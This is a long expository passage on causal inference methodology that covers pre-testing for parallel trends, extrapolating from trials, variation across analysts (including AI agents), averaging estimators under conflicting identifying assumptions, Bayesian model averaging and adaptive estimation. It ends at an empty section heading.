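A *pre-test estimator* is a rule that selects an estimator based on a test on the same data. For example, an analyst might report difference-in-differences only if earlier trends do not differ significantly. In *Pretest with Caution*, Roth (2022) examined how much protection this rule gives. Of 70 papers in three leading economics journals that plotted effects period by period, he used the 12 that had suitable data and met his other criteria. For each paper, he simulated a steady divergence between the groups, keeping the study's number of periods and sampling error. The test counted as passed if no difference before the intervention was individually significant.

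Roth first considered a divergence just steep enough for the test to detect half the time. With this divergence, 95 percent confidence intervals missed the true average effect between 9 and 76 percent of the time, depending on the study, rather than the expected 5 percent. In the most extreme case, the bias was larger than the effect the study had reported. With a divergence that the test would detect 80 percent of the time, the intervals missed the true effect between 14 and 98 percent of the time.

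A simple case illustrates the low power. Suppose an intervention does nothing, but the gap between the treated and comparison groups grows by the same amount each period. The analyst observes one period before the baseline and one after it, with equal sampling error. The gap differs from its baseline value by the same amount in both periods, so if the test detects the earlier difference half the time, the analyst will also find a significant "effect" half the time, ten times as often as she should at the 5% level.

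The bias can also be worse in samples that pass the test. Suppose the treated group's outcome is rising relative to the comparison group's. A sample is more likely to pass if the treated group's baseline measurement is too low by chance, because that hides the rise up to the baseline. But the same low baseline exaggerates the rise afterwards. With equal, independent noise in each period, Roth's formula implies that a divergence the test detects half the time causes an average bias of 1.96 standard errors across all samples, and about 2.36 in those that pass.

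In the 12 studies, keeping only samples that passed the test for parallel pre-treatment trends increased the bias in the first period after treatment by up to 103 percent and the bias in the average effect by up to 48 percent. The bias in the average effect grew in ten studies and shrank in two. In one study, the confidence interval missed the true effect in 49 percent of all samples but in 75 percent of those that passed. Roth proves that, when sampling errors have equal variances and equal positive correlations, this selection always makes the bias worse if the groups diverge steadily in one direction. The proof doesn't cover the Ashenfelter dip, in which earnings fall and then recover. If parallel trends holds, selecting samples that pass an ordinary two-sided test introduces no bias.

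Roth also models what happens if journals publish only studies that pass the test. In the simple case, the test catches the divergence half the time, and the bias it causes is about a fifth larger in the samples that pass. If half of all studies have this divergence and the test wrongly rejects 5 percent of the others, the publication rule lowers the average bias in print by about 17 percent. If nine in ten studies have it, the average bias rises by about 10 percent. Screening therefore works best in fields where most studies are already sound.

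These figures are limited because Roth could examine only published papers, which may over-represent studies with weak tests, and because his main simulations used straight-line divergences. Larger samples help, but how much depends on the divergence that matters. In simulations from *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), tests with a sample of 1,000 detected a divergence of 0.05 standard deviations per period 63 percent of the time. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) proposes a test that uses only untreated observations and avoids the extra distortion if the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, though it can still have low power.

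Roth advises researchers to calculate which divergences their test could detect, and to use their knowledge of the subject to judge which divergences are plausible. He also describes a method that adjusts for divergence instead of testing for it. The method estimates how the groups would have diverged without treatment, using a variable that responds to the suspected confounder but not to the treatment.

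### Using a trial in another group

Sometimes a trial covers one group of patients but not the group of interest. *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* (Hussain, Shih and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of carfilzomib, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. A 2015 trial covered patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment, but no trial covered newly diagnosed patients until 2020. Analysts estimated the drug's effect on newly diagnosed patients from an observational dataset that included both groups, and sometimes reached opposite conclusions.

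Their method has three steps.

1. Apply every candidate estimator to the group that the trial covered, and divide each difference from the trial's result by its standard error.
2. Reject the candidates whose differences are too large to attribute to chance.
3. Apply the remaining candidates to the group without a trial, and report an interval that runs from their lowest lower limit to their highest upper limit.

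The main theorem is that if at least one candidate is right for both groups, a nominal 95 percent interval contains the true effect at least 95 percent of the time in large samples. The method reports the full span of the remaining candidates because a biased estimator can pass the test by chance.

Hussain and colleagues tested the method on the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a trial of hormone therapy alongside an observational study. They made extra, deliberately biased versions of the observational data, hid the trial's results for some subgroups, and tried to recover those results. The table shows averages over the hidden results from 2,368 subgroups.

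| Method | Intervals containing the trial's estimate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Reject, then span the rest | 45% | 0.081 |
| Reject, then average the rest | 28% | 0.058 |
| Span all candidates | 39% | 0.416 |
| Average all candidates | 3% | 0.260 |
| Use only the unbiased study | 44% | 0.068 |

Rejecting candidates first did almost as well as knowing in advance which study was unbiased, and it kept that study 99 percent of the time. Coverage was far below 95 percent partly because the trial's own estimates contain sampling error. However, the method had an important advantage in this test, because the observational study had already reproduced the trial's main results fairly well and so there was a good candidate to find.

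Without such a candidate, an estimator's success in one group may be little evidence that it will work in another. In LaLonde's data, for example, difference-in-differences with the PSID comparison group comes closer to the trial estimate for men, but lagged-outcome adjustment comes closer for women. For a result to carry over, people in both groups must get the treatment for similar reasons, and the trial cannot test whether they do.

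### Choosing after seeing the estimates

An analyst who has already computed several estimates can usually find a respectable argument for the one she prefers. Suppose an intervention has no effect, and four unbiased estimators each have a standard error of 6, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. If she always reports the largest estimate, the effect she reports will average about 4.4.

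Estimates vary widely even when analysts have no evident stake in the answer. For *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) recruited 146 research teams to estimate how DACA affected the chance that eligible people worked full-time. DACA is an American programme that gives some immigrants who arrived as children protection from deportation. All the teams used the same national survey, then repeated the task under stricter instructions. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points for 145 teams, leaving out one that had misunderstood the task.

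| Instructions | Middle half of estimates | Lowest and highest | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of design | 1.4 to 5.1 | −4.9 and 66 | 78% |
| Prescribed treated and comparison groups | 1.5 to 5.8 | −39 and 85 | 60% |
| Same groups, with cleaned data | 3.1 to 5.8 | −81 and 65 | 64% |

Instructing teams to use a difference-in-differences style of comparison did not bring their estimates closer together. Only about a fifth to a quarter of the teams implemented the definition of the treated group exactly, though some errors were as small as using "16 or under" instead of "under 16". The range of the middle half of the estimates narrowed only after the organisers cleaned the data, and even then the fall in overall variance was not statistically significant. Peer review between rounds had no consistent effect.

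Other studies have found similar disagreement. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes one in which 73 teams disagreed about the sign of an effect, and another in which differences among 164 finance teams were comparable to the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. The paper's researchers gave such tasks to AI agents, which disagreed much as the human teams had. Most of the spread came from a few choices of method, and sometimes nearly all of it from one. Fixing the estimand alone does not prevent such disagreement, since in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts who received a pre-specified estimand still produced both negative and positive estimates from one of the datasets.

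Some evidence suggests that analysts' beliefs influence these choices. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents different personas and found that their conclusions tended to match their assigned beliefs, even with the same data and question. They also used agents to map the plausible analyses of an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had studied. The most extreme 5 percent of that map contained 13.5 percent of the analyses the human teams reported. This may reflect selective reporting, but *When AI Analysts Disagree* found that agents explore fewer options than people do, which could make ordinary human choices look extreme.

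An analyst can avoid picking a favourite result by committing to a plan before she sees the estimates. A useful plan specifies the estimand, the estimator, the comparison group and the baseline years, as well as which tests she will run, how large a violation they must be able to detect, and what she will do if one fails. The DACA results suggest that the plan should include working code for cleaning the data, because a description in words leaves too many choices open. When the outcomes already exist, she can write and test the code on the years before the intervention, or ask a colleague to withhold the later outcomes. Even with a plan, the estimate will be biased if the chosen estimator relies on a false assumption.

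### When one estimate is enough

Choosing one estimator is justified when evidence from outside the estimates supports its assumption and counts against the alternatives. If caseworkers saw only applicants' earnings for the previous year and offered places more often to those who had earned less, that would support using lagged-outcome adjustment. The analyst should also have chosen in advance, and her tests should have been able to detect a violation large enough to change the decision. If a trial in another group guides the choice, she needs grounds to think that people in both groups got the treatment for similar reasons.

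Choosing one estimator is also fairly harmless when every credible estimator leads to the same decision, as with the Elbe flood, unless they all share an error.

The New Jersey minimum wage case meets neither condition. The two main estimates are far apart, and an analyst cannot check earlier trends to help decide between them because there was only one survey before the wage rise.

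## Averaging across assumptions

An analyst who can't choose between the two New Jersey estimates might report their average. Difference-in-differences gives a gain of 2.446 employees per restaurant and lagged-outcome adjustment gives 0.302, so the equally weighted average is about 1.37. Good evidence supports averaging when the estimators share an identifying assumption and differ only in how they fit the model. But the New Jersey estimators rest on conflicting assumptions, a case this evidence doesn't cover.

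### Ten methods, one assumption

Antonelli and Cefalu (2019), in *Averaging causal estimators in high dimensions*, study data with many recorded characteristics, sometimes more than there are people. Ordinary regression breaks down on such data, and statisticians have developed many methods for deciding what to adjust for. Antonelli and Cefalu average ten of these methods with equal weights. All ten rely on unconfoundedness.

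Equal weights are a fallback for when the weights that minimise mean squared error can't be estimated reliably. Those weights depend on each estimator's bias and on the correlations between the estimators' errors. Antonelli and Cefalu note that nobody has a method for estimating the biases from observational data, and the correlations are also hard to estimate with so many characteristics.

In the five main simulated settings, the average always had a lower mean squared error than the median of the ten methods. Its error was usually close to that of the best single method, and in one setting it was slightly lower. The best single method differed between settings, so an analyst could not have picked it in advance.

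Averaging improves precision less when the estimators' errors are more strongly correlated. If ten estimators have equal standard errors and a correlation of r between every pair, the variance of their average is (0.1 + 0.9r) times the variance of one. With r = 0.9, averaging cuts the standard error by about 5 percent, and with r = 0.5 by about a quarter. Antonelli and Cefalu also ran 66 analyses of an American health survey. Most correlations between estimators were above 0.9, though some fell as low as 0.4 in samples with more than one characteristic for every four people. In about 30 percent of the analyses, the effect was statistically significant under some methods but not others.

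These results provide little evidence about New Jersey, because unconfoundedness was true in the simulations by construction and the methods went wrong only through noise and imperfect fitting. When every analysis identifies the same effect, a weighted average also identifies it, provided the weights are fixed and add up to 1, as García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026) explain in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*. The choice of weights then affects only precision. In New Jersey, the two estimates would probably still differ with unlimited data, so the number the average approached would depend on the weights.

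### The bias of an average

The bias of an average is the average of the biases. In the filter example, difference-in-differences gives −14 and lagged-outcome adjustment gives −6, so their equal average is −10. If parallel trends holds, the two estimators have biases of 0 and +8, and their average has a bias of +4. If ignorability given past outcomes holds, the biases are −8 and 0, and the average's is −4. For an analyst who is sure that one of the two assumptions is true, averaging therefore gives a bias of 4 in absolute value, while choosing one estimator gives a bias of either 0 or 8.

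Averaging has a more general guarantee, which is simple algebra. For any set of estimates,

(average − truth)² = mean of (estimate − truth)² − mean of (estimate − average)².

The last term can't be negative, so the squared error of the average never exceeds the mean of the separate squared errors. That mean is the squared error an analyst would expect if she picked one estimate at random, so averaging is better than a random pick whenever the estimates differ.

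The equal average of the four filter estimates (−20, −14, −6 and +6) is −8.5. If the true effect is −14, the squared errors of the estimates are 36, 0, 64 and 400, with a mean of 125, while the squared error of the average is 30.25. The difference of 94.75 is the variance of the four estimates, so it would be the same if the true effect were −50.

Manski (2016), in *Interpreting Point Predictions*, explains algebraically why the mean of a set of forecasts tends to be more accurate than the individual forecasts, a pattern often called the wisdom of crowds. The identity above also holds for implausible estimates. Adding an absurd fifth estimate of +100 would widen the spread and so increase the advantage of averaging over picking an estimate at random, but it would also move the average to +13.2.

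It is harder for an average to improve on the better of two estimates than on one picked at random. An equal average has a smaller bias than the better estimate only if the two biases have opposite signs and the larger is less than three times the smaller in magnitude. With biases of +2 and −5, the average has a bias of −1.5, but with +2 and −7 its bias is −2.5, which is worse than using the first estimate alone.

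So if either assumption is exactly true, the average is worse than the estimator that relies on it. Averaging beats both estimators only when both assumptions are false and the errors roughly cancel out. For the filter, this would require 70 to 90 percent of the initial gap between the services to have lasted.

LaLonde's job-training data illustrate the arithmetic with real estimates. The table gives each estimate minus the trial's result, in dollars a year.

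| Comparison | Difference-in-differences | Lagged-outcome adjustment | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, PSID | −461 | −3,266 | −1,864 |
| Men, CPS | +828 | −2,429 | −801 |
| Women, PSID | +2,246 | +895 | +1,571 |
| Women, CPS | +2,727 | +363 | +1,545 |

The average has a smaller error than the better estimator only for men with the CPS, and by just $27. In the other three rows, both errors have the same sign, so they don't cancel when averaged.

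But the better estimator differed between men and women. Using the same method for all four comparisons would have given a root mean squared error of about $1,500 with the average, $1,800 with difference-in-differences and $2,100 with lagged-outcome adjustment. I think this favours averaging only modestly, because the four comparisons share two trial benchmarks and an error of $1,500 is larger than either of the effects LaLonde was trying to recover.

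The analyst has to argue from outside the estimates whether their biases cancel. García Meixide and Ríos Insua stress that close agreement between analyses does not imply that their biases average to zero, and neither does a statistical model fitted to them. Ding and Li prove which way each of these two estimators errs when the other's assumption is true. In that case the other estimator has no bias, so their result gives no reason to expect the average to be more accurate than both.

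### The assumption behind the average

An average of estimates is itself an estimate, and it has an identifying assumption of its own. Difference-in-differences subtracts the whole of the first-quarter gap between the services (b = 1), and lagged-outcome adjustment subtracts 0.6 of it. Averaging the two gives

½(6 − 20 × 1) + ½(6 − 20 × 0.6) = 6 − 20 × 0.8 = −10.

This is the estimator with b = 0.8, which is right if 80 percent of the gap would have lasted, leaving the filtered service with a rate of 40. An analyst who reports −10 as a compromise between two assumptions is in effect making this third assumption instead.

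The before-after estimator has no b, but it also gives a value for the missing rate N, so the same reasoning applies. The four estimators use 50, 24, 44 and 36 for N. The equal average of these values is 38.5, so the averaged estimate is 30 − 38.5 = −8.5.

The 80 percent figure would be correct if, for example, half of the initial gap came from lasting differences between the companies' customers, and the other half arose because accounts were more likely to get the filter after an unlucky quarter, with 60 percent of that second half lasting. The weights would then be the shares of the gap due to each cause, and the analyst could look for evidence of those shares in the companies' records.

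A mixture of causes doesn't justify equal weights, however. In the earlier job training example, where both a temporary dip and lasting disadvantages decided who enrolled, the true effect was $1,000. Difference-in-differences gave $4,000 and lagged-outcome adjustment gave zero, so the equal average is $2,000, twice the true effect. The correct weights would have been one quarter on difference-in-differences and three quarters on lagged-outcome adjustment.

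An equally weighted average also depends on which estimates the analyst includes. If she adds two more versions of lagged-outcome adjustment to the four filter estimates, and both give −6, the average moves from −8.5 to −7.7, though she has learned nothing about the filter. García Meixide and Ríos Insua recommend grouping algebraically equivalent formulas so that no analysis counts twice. Attaching the weights to assumptions instead of estimators would be a sensible further step.

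One defence of a midpoint, which requires no probabilities, is that it has the smallest possible worst-case error if the truth lies between the two estimates. Park and Sasaki defend their hybrid in a similar way, but they allow the analyst to report only one of the three estimates. In the earlier example, the hybrid could be wrong by as much as 2,500, whereas the midpoint of 0 and 4,000 could be wrong by at most 2,000. But the hybrid rests on an assumption that people can argue about, and nobody has a comparable reason to believe that the effect is 2,000.

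### Weighting each assumption by its probability

Many analysts select a model and then proceed as if it had generated the data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues argue in *Bayesian model averaging* that this leads to over-confident inferences and to decisions that are riskier than people realise. The Bayesian alternative is to average over the models, weighting each by its probability.

Suppose the analyst evaluating the filter has studied how the two companies operate and thinks that exactly one of the four identifying assumptions is true. She gives each assumption the probability below.

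| Estimator | Probability of its assumption | Estimate | Probability × estimate | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 0.50 | −14 | −7.0 | 3.1 |
| Lagged-outcome adjustment | 0.30 | −6 | −1.8 | 9.1 |
| Before-after | 0.15 | −20 | −3.0 | 10.8 |
| Post-only comparison | 0.05 | +6 | +0.3 | 15.3 |
| Total | 1.00 | | −11.5 | about 38 |

If she reports a number d, her expected squared error is the sum of pᵢ(d − eᵢ)², where eᵢ is an estimate and pᵢ the probability of its assumption. This sum is smallest when its slope with respect to d, 2(d − Σpᵢeᵢ), is zero, so the best single number under squared loss is the probability-weighted mean, −11.5.

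The last column multiplies each probability by the squared distance between the estimate and −11.5. The square root of the total, about 6.2, is the standard deviation due to disagreement between the assumptions alone. The post-only comparison has a probability of only 0.05 but accounts for 40 percent of the variance, because its estimate is far from the others.

Sampling error adds to the variation across models. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) splits the total variance, as is usual, into the average variance within each model and the variance of the estimates across models. If each filter estimate had a standard error of 3, the total variance would be about 9 + 38 = 47, for a standard deviation of 6.9. An analyst who reported difference-in-differences alone would report the standard error of 3 and leave out the variation across models. Counting more conversations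 would shrink that standard error but not the standard deviation across models, which is 6.2.

The case for reporting −11.5 depends on squared loss. If the loss from an error is instead proportional to its size, the best estimate to report is the median, which is −14 here, and the analyst should select difference-in-differences. Even under squared loss the gain is modest, with an expected squared error of about 38 for −11.5 and about 45 for −14.

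The mean is useful for some decisions whatever one thinks of squared loss. Suppose the value of the filter is proportional to the number of harmful outputs it prevents, and it must prevent 10 per 10,000 conversations to justify its running cost. The company should then keep it, because the expected reduction is 11.5 per 10,000. There is still a 35 percent chance that the filter prevents only 6, or causes 6, and so is not worth its cost.

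The analyst's own probabilities imply that −11.5 cannot be the true effect. García Meixide and Ríos Insua point out that if at least one assumption holds, the true effect is one of the candidate values, and the average generally doesn't equal any of them. This doesn't count against using −11.5 in the company's decision, but it is a good reason not to present it as a finding about the filter.

### Probabilities that data cannot change

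In ordinary Bayesian model averaging, the analyst's initial probabilities soon matter less as data come in. She multiplies each model's probability by the probability that the model gave to the observed data, then rescales the results to add up to 1, so models that predicted the data well gain weight.

The filter data can't change the probabilities assigned to the four assumptions. All four concern N, the unobserved rate, and are compatible with any set of observed averages, so none of them predicted the table better than the others. A probability of 0.5 for parallel trends will still be 0.5 after another million conversations.

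Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2022), in *Uncertain identification*, prove this in general. They call models indistinguishable if the models allow the same distributions of observable data. If the analyst also has the same prior beliefs about the observable quantities under every model, the data never change the models' probabilities, however large the sample. Similarly, in a small example in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, three causal diagrams fit the data equally well, but the effect of one variable on another is zero under some of them and non-zero under the rest. Even unlimited observational data can't show whether the effect is zero.

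Data can change the models' probabilities when some models rule out patterns that others allow. In large samples, a model that the data contradict ends up with a probability of zero. Among the remaining models, the analyst's initial probabilities still matter, and models that ruled out more gain weight. Suppose two models start at 0.5 each. One is compatible with any data, and the other only with patterns to which the analyst gave a prior probability of 0.25. If the data fit the stricter model, its probability approaches 0.8 under the rule that Giacomini and colleagues derive.

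This is of limited help with quasi-experiments. If the analyst defines the parallel-trends assumption to cover every quarter, data from the quarters before treatment can raise or lower its probability, but she still has to judge separately whether the trends would have stayed parallel had there been no treatment.

Probabilities can also change because the analyst gave the models different priors for observable quantities. In one of Giacomini and colleagues' applications, the probability of a detailed structural model of the American economy fell from 0.5 to 0.13 when they compared it with a looser model. The drop reflects how well each model and its priors predicted the observed series. A model can predict them poorly for reasons unrelated to its causal assumption.

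### Averaging an estimate with a range

Some assumptions are too weak to give a single estimate. Suppose the analyst gives parallel trends a probability of 0.5. If parallel trends fails, she assumes only that between none and all of the gap between the services would have lasted, which puts the effect between −14 and +6.

She could spread her remaining probability over that range and carry on as before. The shape of the spread would then affect her answer however much data she had, and she has no basis for choosing it. Giacomini and colleagues instead allow every possible spread over the range, and average its two ends with the single estimate:

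0.5 × (−14) + 0.5 × [−14, +6] = [−14, −4].

The result is a range of means, narrower than the weak assumption alone would allow. Here the whole range is below zero.

They also work backwards from a conclusion to find how probable the strong assumption must be to support it. If parallel trends holds with probability w, the upper end of the range is −14w + 6(1 − w), or 6 − 20w, which is below zero when w is more than 0.3. A reader who thinks parallel trends is more than 30 percent likely to hold should therefore expect the filter to have reduced harmful outputs.

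Giacomini and colleagues use this to study whether an unexpected rise in interest rates reduces output, with quarterly American data from 1965 to 2005. Their strict model gives a single estimate by assuming that neither output growth nor inflation reacts within the same quarter. The assumption about inflation is controversial, so a looser model drops it. Averaging the two models gives a wholly negative range of mean output responses three quarters later only if the strict model has a probability above 0.28. With a different loose model, which restricts only the direction in which inflation and interest rates respond, the threshold rises to 0.83.

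These thresholds apply only to the mean responses. When the researchers gave the models equal prior weight and allowed for the remaining uncertainty, the 90 percent regions still included increases in output.

I find a threshold probability for an assumption more useful than an average with weights chosen by the analyst, because readers can compare the threshold with their own view of the assumption. For New Jersey, if one of the two assumptions is true, the probability of parallel trends must be at least about 0.33 for the expected gain to be one or more employees per restaurant.

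### When every assumption is false

The probabilities in the table add up to 1, so the possibility that all four assumptions are false gets zero probability. Few analysts would defend that, since even parallel trends is seldom exactly true of real services.

As one remedy, *A Subjective Bayesian Approach to Address Unchecked Assumptions in a Causal Analysis* (2026) uses a mixture of two models, one in which the identifying assumptions all hold and another in which at least one fails, without specifying how. The method shows how the conclusion weakens as the analyst puts less probability on the assumptions, and gives a threshold much like the one in *Uncertain identification*. It does not necessarily improve the estimate.

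For the filter, suppose the analyst gives a probability of 0.2 to all four assumptions failing, and thinks that in that case the effect is centred on −11.5 with a standard deviation of 15. Her mean stays the same, but the variance becomes 0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 225, or about 76, and the standard deviation rises from 6.2 to 8.7. She has no data for choosing the 0.2 or the 15, but rough guesses are better than setting the probability that all four fail to zero when she does not believe it is zero.

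A related criticism is that an average is unbiased in general only if the assumptions behind every component are true. Antonelli and Cefalu reply that these assumptions are untestable, and that averaging limits the damage if one of them is badly wrong. Their reply is fair when one method out of ten fails and the rest are nearly right, but much less persuasive with two estimators, where a badly wrong one has half the weight.

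Averaging does not remove an error that the estimates share. Suppose the filter makes some harmful outputs harder to detect, so that the service's real rate in the second quarter was 35 rather than the measured 30. All four estimates use the 30, so each overstates the filter's benefit by 5, and so does any average of them. The standard deviation of 6.2 does not reflect this error.

### Averaging answers to different questions

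All the estimates so far are meant to measure the same quantity, the filter's effect on the service that adopted it. When the estimands differ, an average can be misleading even if each estimate is right.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua split the error of an average into two parts, the weighted average of the biases and the weighted average of the differences between each analysis's estimand and the one the analyst wants. In their example, a treatment has an effect of 0 in one group of patients and 2 in another group of the same size, so the average effect is 1. Two unbiased studies estimate these effects with variances of 0.01 and 1 respectively. An analyst who weights them by precision, as is common when pooling studies, gets an expected value of about 0.02, which almost entirely reflects the group whose effect was estimated more precisely.

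In *Combining evidence from multiple analyses estimating causal effects*, an online discussion in the OHDSI network of health-data researchers, one participant asks how to combine several analyses of the same drug exposure. The participant had considered Bayesian model averaging, but the standard software is for models that differ only in their choice of predictors. Some of these analyses compare different patients, while others compare periods in the same patient's life. Another participant doubts the value of combining an effect on the treated with an effect on the whole population, because it is unclear what the result would mean.

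A third paper describes a case in which averaging would throw away the most useful finding. Researchers found a positive association between antibiotics in pregnancy and asthma in the child when they compared children in the ordinary way, but not when they compared siblings. They interpreted this as a sign that the sibling comparison dealt better with confounding within families. Averaging the two estimates would have given a weaker association and concealed the evidence that something about the families explained it.

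## Setting the weights from data and past studies

More data on the filter cannot change an analyst's probabilities for the four assumptions, but data can help her estimate one estimator's bias if she trusts another to be unbiased. The gap between the two is an estimate of that bias, and she can set the weights according to its size. Without an estimator she trusts, she has to base the weights on something else, such as how well each estimator predicts outcomes she already knows or how far each design has been wrong in the past.

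### A noisy estimator and a precise one

Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2024), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, show how to combine a noisy estimator that the analyst assumes is unbiased with a precise one that may be biased. Their main example is a study of how newspapers affected turnout in American presidential elections from 1868 to 1928. The original researchers regressed changes in each county's turnout on changes in its number of newspapers, and found that an extra newspaper raised turnout by 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09.

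Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille later showed that this kind of regression estimates a weighted combination of the effects in different counties and years, and that 46 percent of the weights were negative. Negative weights do no harm if a newspaper has the same effect everywhere, but if effects vary, a large gain in a county with a negative weight pulls the estimate down. Their estimator uses only positive weights and gives 0.43, with a standard error of 0.14.

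Armstrong and colleagues treat the 0.43 estimate as unbiased. Here "unbiased" means only that it is free of the problem with the weights, because both estimators still depend on parallel trends.

Let b be the unknown bias of the precise estimator. Its mean squared error is b² + 0.09², while that of the noisy estimator is 0.14² whatever b is. The precise estimator is therefore better if b is smaller than about 0.107 in either direction. The obvious estimate of b is 0.26 − 0.43 = −0.17, but this is itself noisy. If mixing in the noisy estimator could not improve the precise one when b is zero, which is very nearly the case in these data, the variance of the difference is

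0.14² − 0.09² = 0.0115,

and its standard error is 0.107. The standardised difference is −0.17 / 0.107, or about −1.6.

A conventional pre-test compares 1.6 with 1.96, finds no significant difference and selects 0.26. Armstrong and colleagues recommend *soft thresholding* instead, with a much lower threshold of 0.64. If the standardised difference is below the threshold, the analyst uses the precise estimate. Otherwise she starts from the unbiased estimate and moves towards the precise one by 0.64 standard errors of the difference:

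0.43 − 0.64 × 0.107 = 0.36.

This puts a weight of 1 − 0.64/1.6, or 0.6, on the unbiased estimate. The weight would be 0.79 if the standardised difference were 3, and zero if it were 0.5. The weight changes smoothly, whereas the pre-test's estimate jumps from one value to the other at 1.96.

When the precise estimator is fully efficient, the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two variances, which is 0.41 here. A smaller ratio means that the precise estimator reduces variance more, so the threshold is higher.

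Subtracting the whole estimated bias from the precise estimate just gives the noisy estimate again, since 0.26 − (−0.17) = 0.43. *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) shows that, in general, removing the bias loses exactly the precision that the analyst gained by accepting it.

### Error relative to an oracle

Armstrong and colleagues judge these rules against an oracle who knows how large the bias could be, but not its direction, and picks the estimator with the smallest worst-case error under that limit. An analyst without this knowledge cannot match the oracle for every size of bias. The *optimally adaptive* estimator minimises the largest percentage by which its mean squared error can exceed the oracle's. Soft thresholding is a simple approximation to it.

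| Estimator | Estimate | Worst case, compared with the unbiased estimator | Worst case, compared with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimator alone | 0.43 | no increase | +145% |
| Precise estimator alone | 0.26 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Pre-test at 1.96 | 0.26 | +87% | +134% |
| Optimally adaptive | 0.36 | +39% | +44% |
| Soft thresholding at 0.64 | 0.36 | +25% | +46% |

Armstrong and colleagues also give lower figures for the pre-test, 75 and 118 percent, but their error formula reproduces the 87 percent in the table. The ranking is the same with either set of figures.

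The pre-test does well when the bias is tiny, because it usually selects the precise estimator, and when the bias is huge, because it almost always selects the unbiased one. It does worst in between, such as when the bias is about two standard errors of the difference. The test then misses the bias half the time, and each miss leaves the full bias in the estimate.

When the bias is zero, soft thresholding has a mean squared error about 40 percent lower than the unbiased estimator's, and in the worst case it is 25 percent higher. This trade-off is reasonable for an analyst who thinks the bias is probably small but can't put a limit on it.

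De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille proposed a different rule, which gives the unbiased estimate a weight of T² / (T² + 1), where T is the standardised difference. In the newspaper example, this weight is 0.38. The rule resembles Gelman and Vákár's fraction V / (V + s²), but it bases the likely size of the bias on a single observed difference instead of 38 experiments. Its worst case is only 15 percent above the unbiased estimator, but 68 percent above the oracle.

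None of these methods produces a shorter confidence interval that is valid for every possible bias. Armstrong and colleagues cite a proof that any interval that is valid in this way must on average be nearly as long as the one around the unbiased estimate. In the newspaper example, an interval of 0.36 ± 0.27 contains the true effect between 93 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the bias. If the analyst reports the interval for whichever estimator the pre-test selects, coverage can fall to 67 percent.

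### Which estimator to trust

The analyst must decide which estimator is unbiased before using the data to set the weights. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026), which uses a similar approach, calls the choice of which condition remains valid "unavoidable".

In the filter example, the choice matters more than the weights. Suppose difference-in-differences gives −14 with a standard error of 3, lagged-outcome adjustment gives −6 with a standard error of 2, and their errors are related in the same way as in the newspaper study. The standard error of the difference between the two estimates is then √(9 − 4), or about 2.2, and the threshold is again about 0.64.

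- An analyst who trusts difference-in-differences moves 0.64 × 2.2 = 1.4 towards the other estimate and reports −12.6.
- An analyst who trusts lagged-outcome adjustment has nothing to gain from the noisier estimate and reports −6.

With a hundred times as much data, the first analyst would report −13.9 and the second would still report −6. As the sample grows, the trade-off between bias and noise that adaptive estimation deals with disappears, but the conflict between parallel trends and ignorability given past outcomes remains.

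The method therefore suits cases where one estimator requires all of the other's assumptions and at least one more, as in the newspaper example. The regression there requires parallel trends and roughly constant effects, while the alternative requires only parallel trends. In the New Jersey example, neither estimator's assumptions include all of the other's.

Adaptation also works badly when the trusted estimator is extremely noisy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with Angrist and Krueger's study of schooling and earnings. A simple comparison suggests that each extra year of school raises earnings by 7.1 percent, but people who stay in school longer may differ in ability. Angrist and Krueger also used the fact that men born early in the year leave school with slightly less education, which gives an estimate of 10.2 percent. The variance of this second estimate is more than 6,000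 times that of the first.

The standardised difference is about 1.3, below the threshold of 2.07, so soft thresholding gives 7.1 percent, as a pre-test would. Soft thresholding's worst-case error is more than five times that of the trusted estimator. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that a sceptic would accept this, and offer a version that limits the increase in worst-case error to 50 percent. This version gives 8.0 percent with the optimal estimator and 8.5 percent with soft thresholding.

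The standard version also treats positive and negative biases alike. An analyst who knows that trainees' earnings were recovering from a temporary dip has a good idea which way the difference-in-differences estimate is biased, but would need to add that knowledge separately.

### Ranking LaLonde's comparison groups

A ranking can add information to the trusted estimate. In an appendix, Armstrong and colleagues use the Dehejia–Wahba sample of men to combine three estimates of the effect of Supported Work.

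| Source of the untreated men | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trial's control group | 1,794 | 668 |
| CPS, after removing poor matches | 1,362 | 741 |
| Full CPS | 794 | 618 |

If the trial estimate is unbiased and removing poor matches does not make the bias worse, there are three possibilities: neither Current Population Survey (CPS) estimate is biased, only the full CPS estimate is, or both are.

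If all three estimates were unbiased, the best combination of them would be $1,210. A test rejects that assumption (p = 0.04) but doesn't reject that the trial and trimmed CPS estimates are both unbiased, so an analyst who pre-tests would combine those two and report $1,629. The adaptive estimate is close, at $1,597, but its mean squared error is at most 7.7 percent above the lowest achievable, whichever estimates are biased. The corresponding maximum is 47.5 percent for the pre-test and 26 percent for the trial alone.

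The adaptive estimator does this by giving up a little accuracy in each case. Relative to the trial alone, its error is 14.5 percent lower if neither CPS estimate is biased and up to 7.7 percent higher if both are. Armstrong and colleagues think figures this small would let optimists and sceptics agree on one estimate without first agreeing about the bias. Their argument is more convincing here than for the newspapers, where the equivalent increase in error is 44 percent.

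An analyst without a trial has no first row, but she could still use the method if a lottery decided who was treated in one district, or if another small part of the data offered a comparison she trusted as much. The effect in that part would also have to be the one she wants to estimate. Otherwise, the adjustment would count a real difference in effects as bias. She would also need evidence for the ranking, because trimming improved the CPS estimates in this sample but brought the PSID estimates together on the wrong side of zero.

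### Weighting by predictive accuracy

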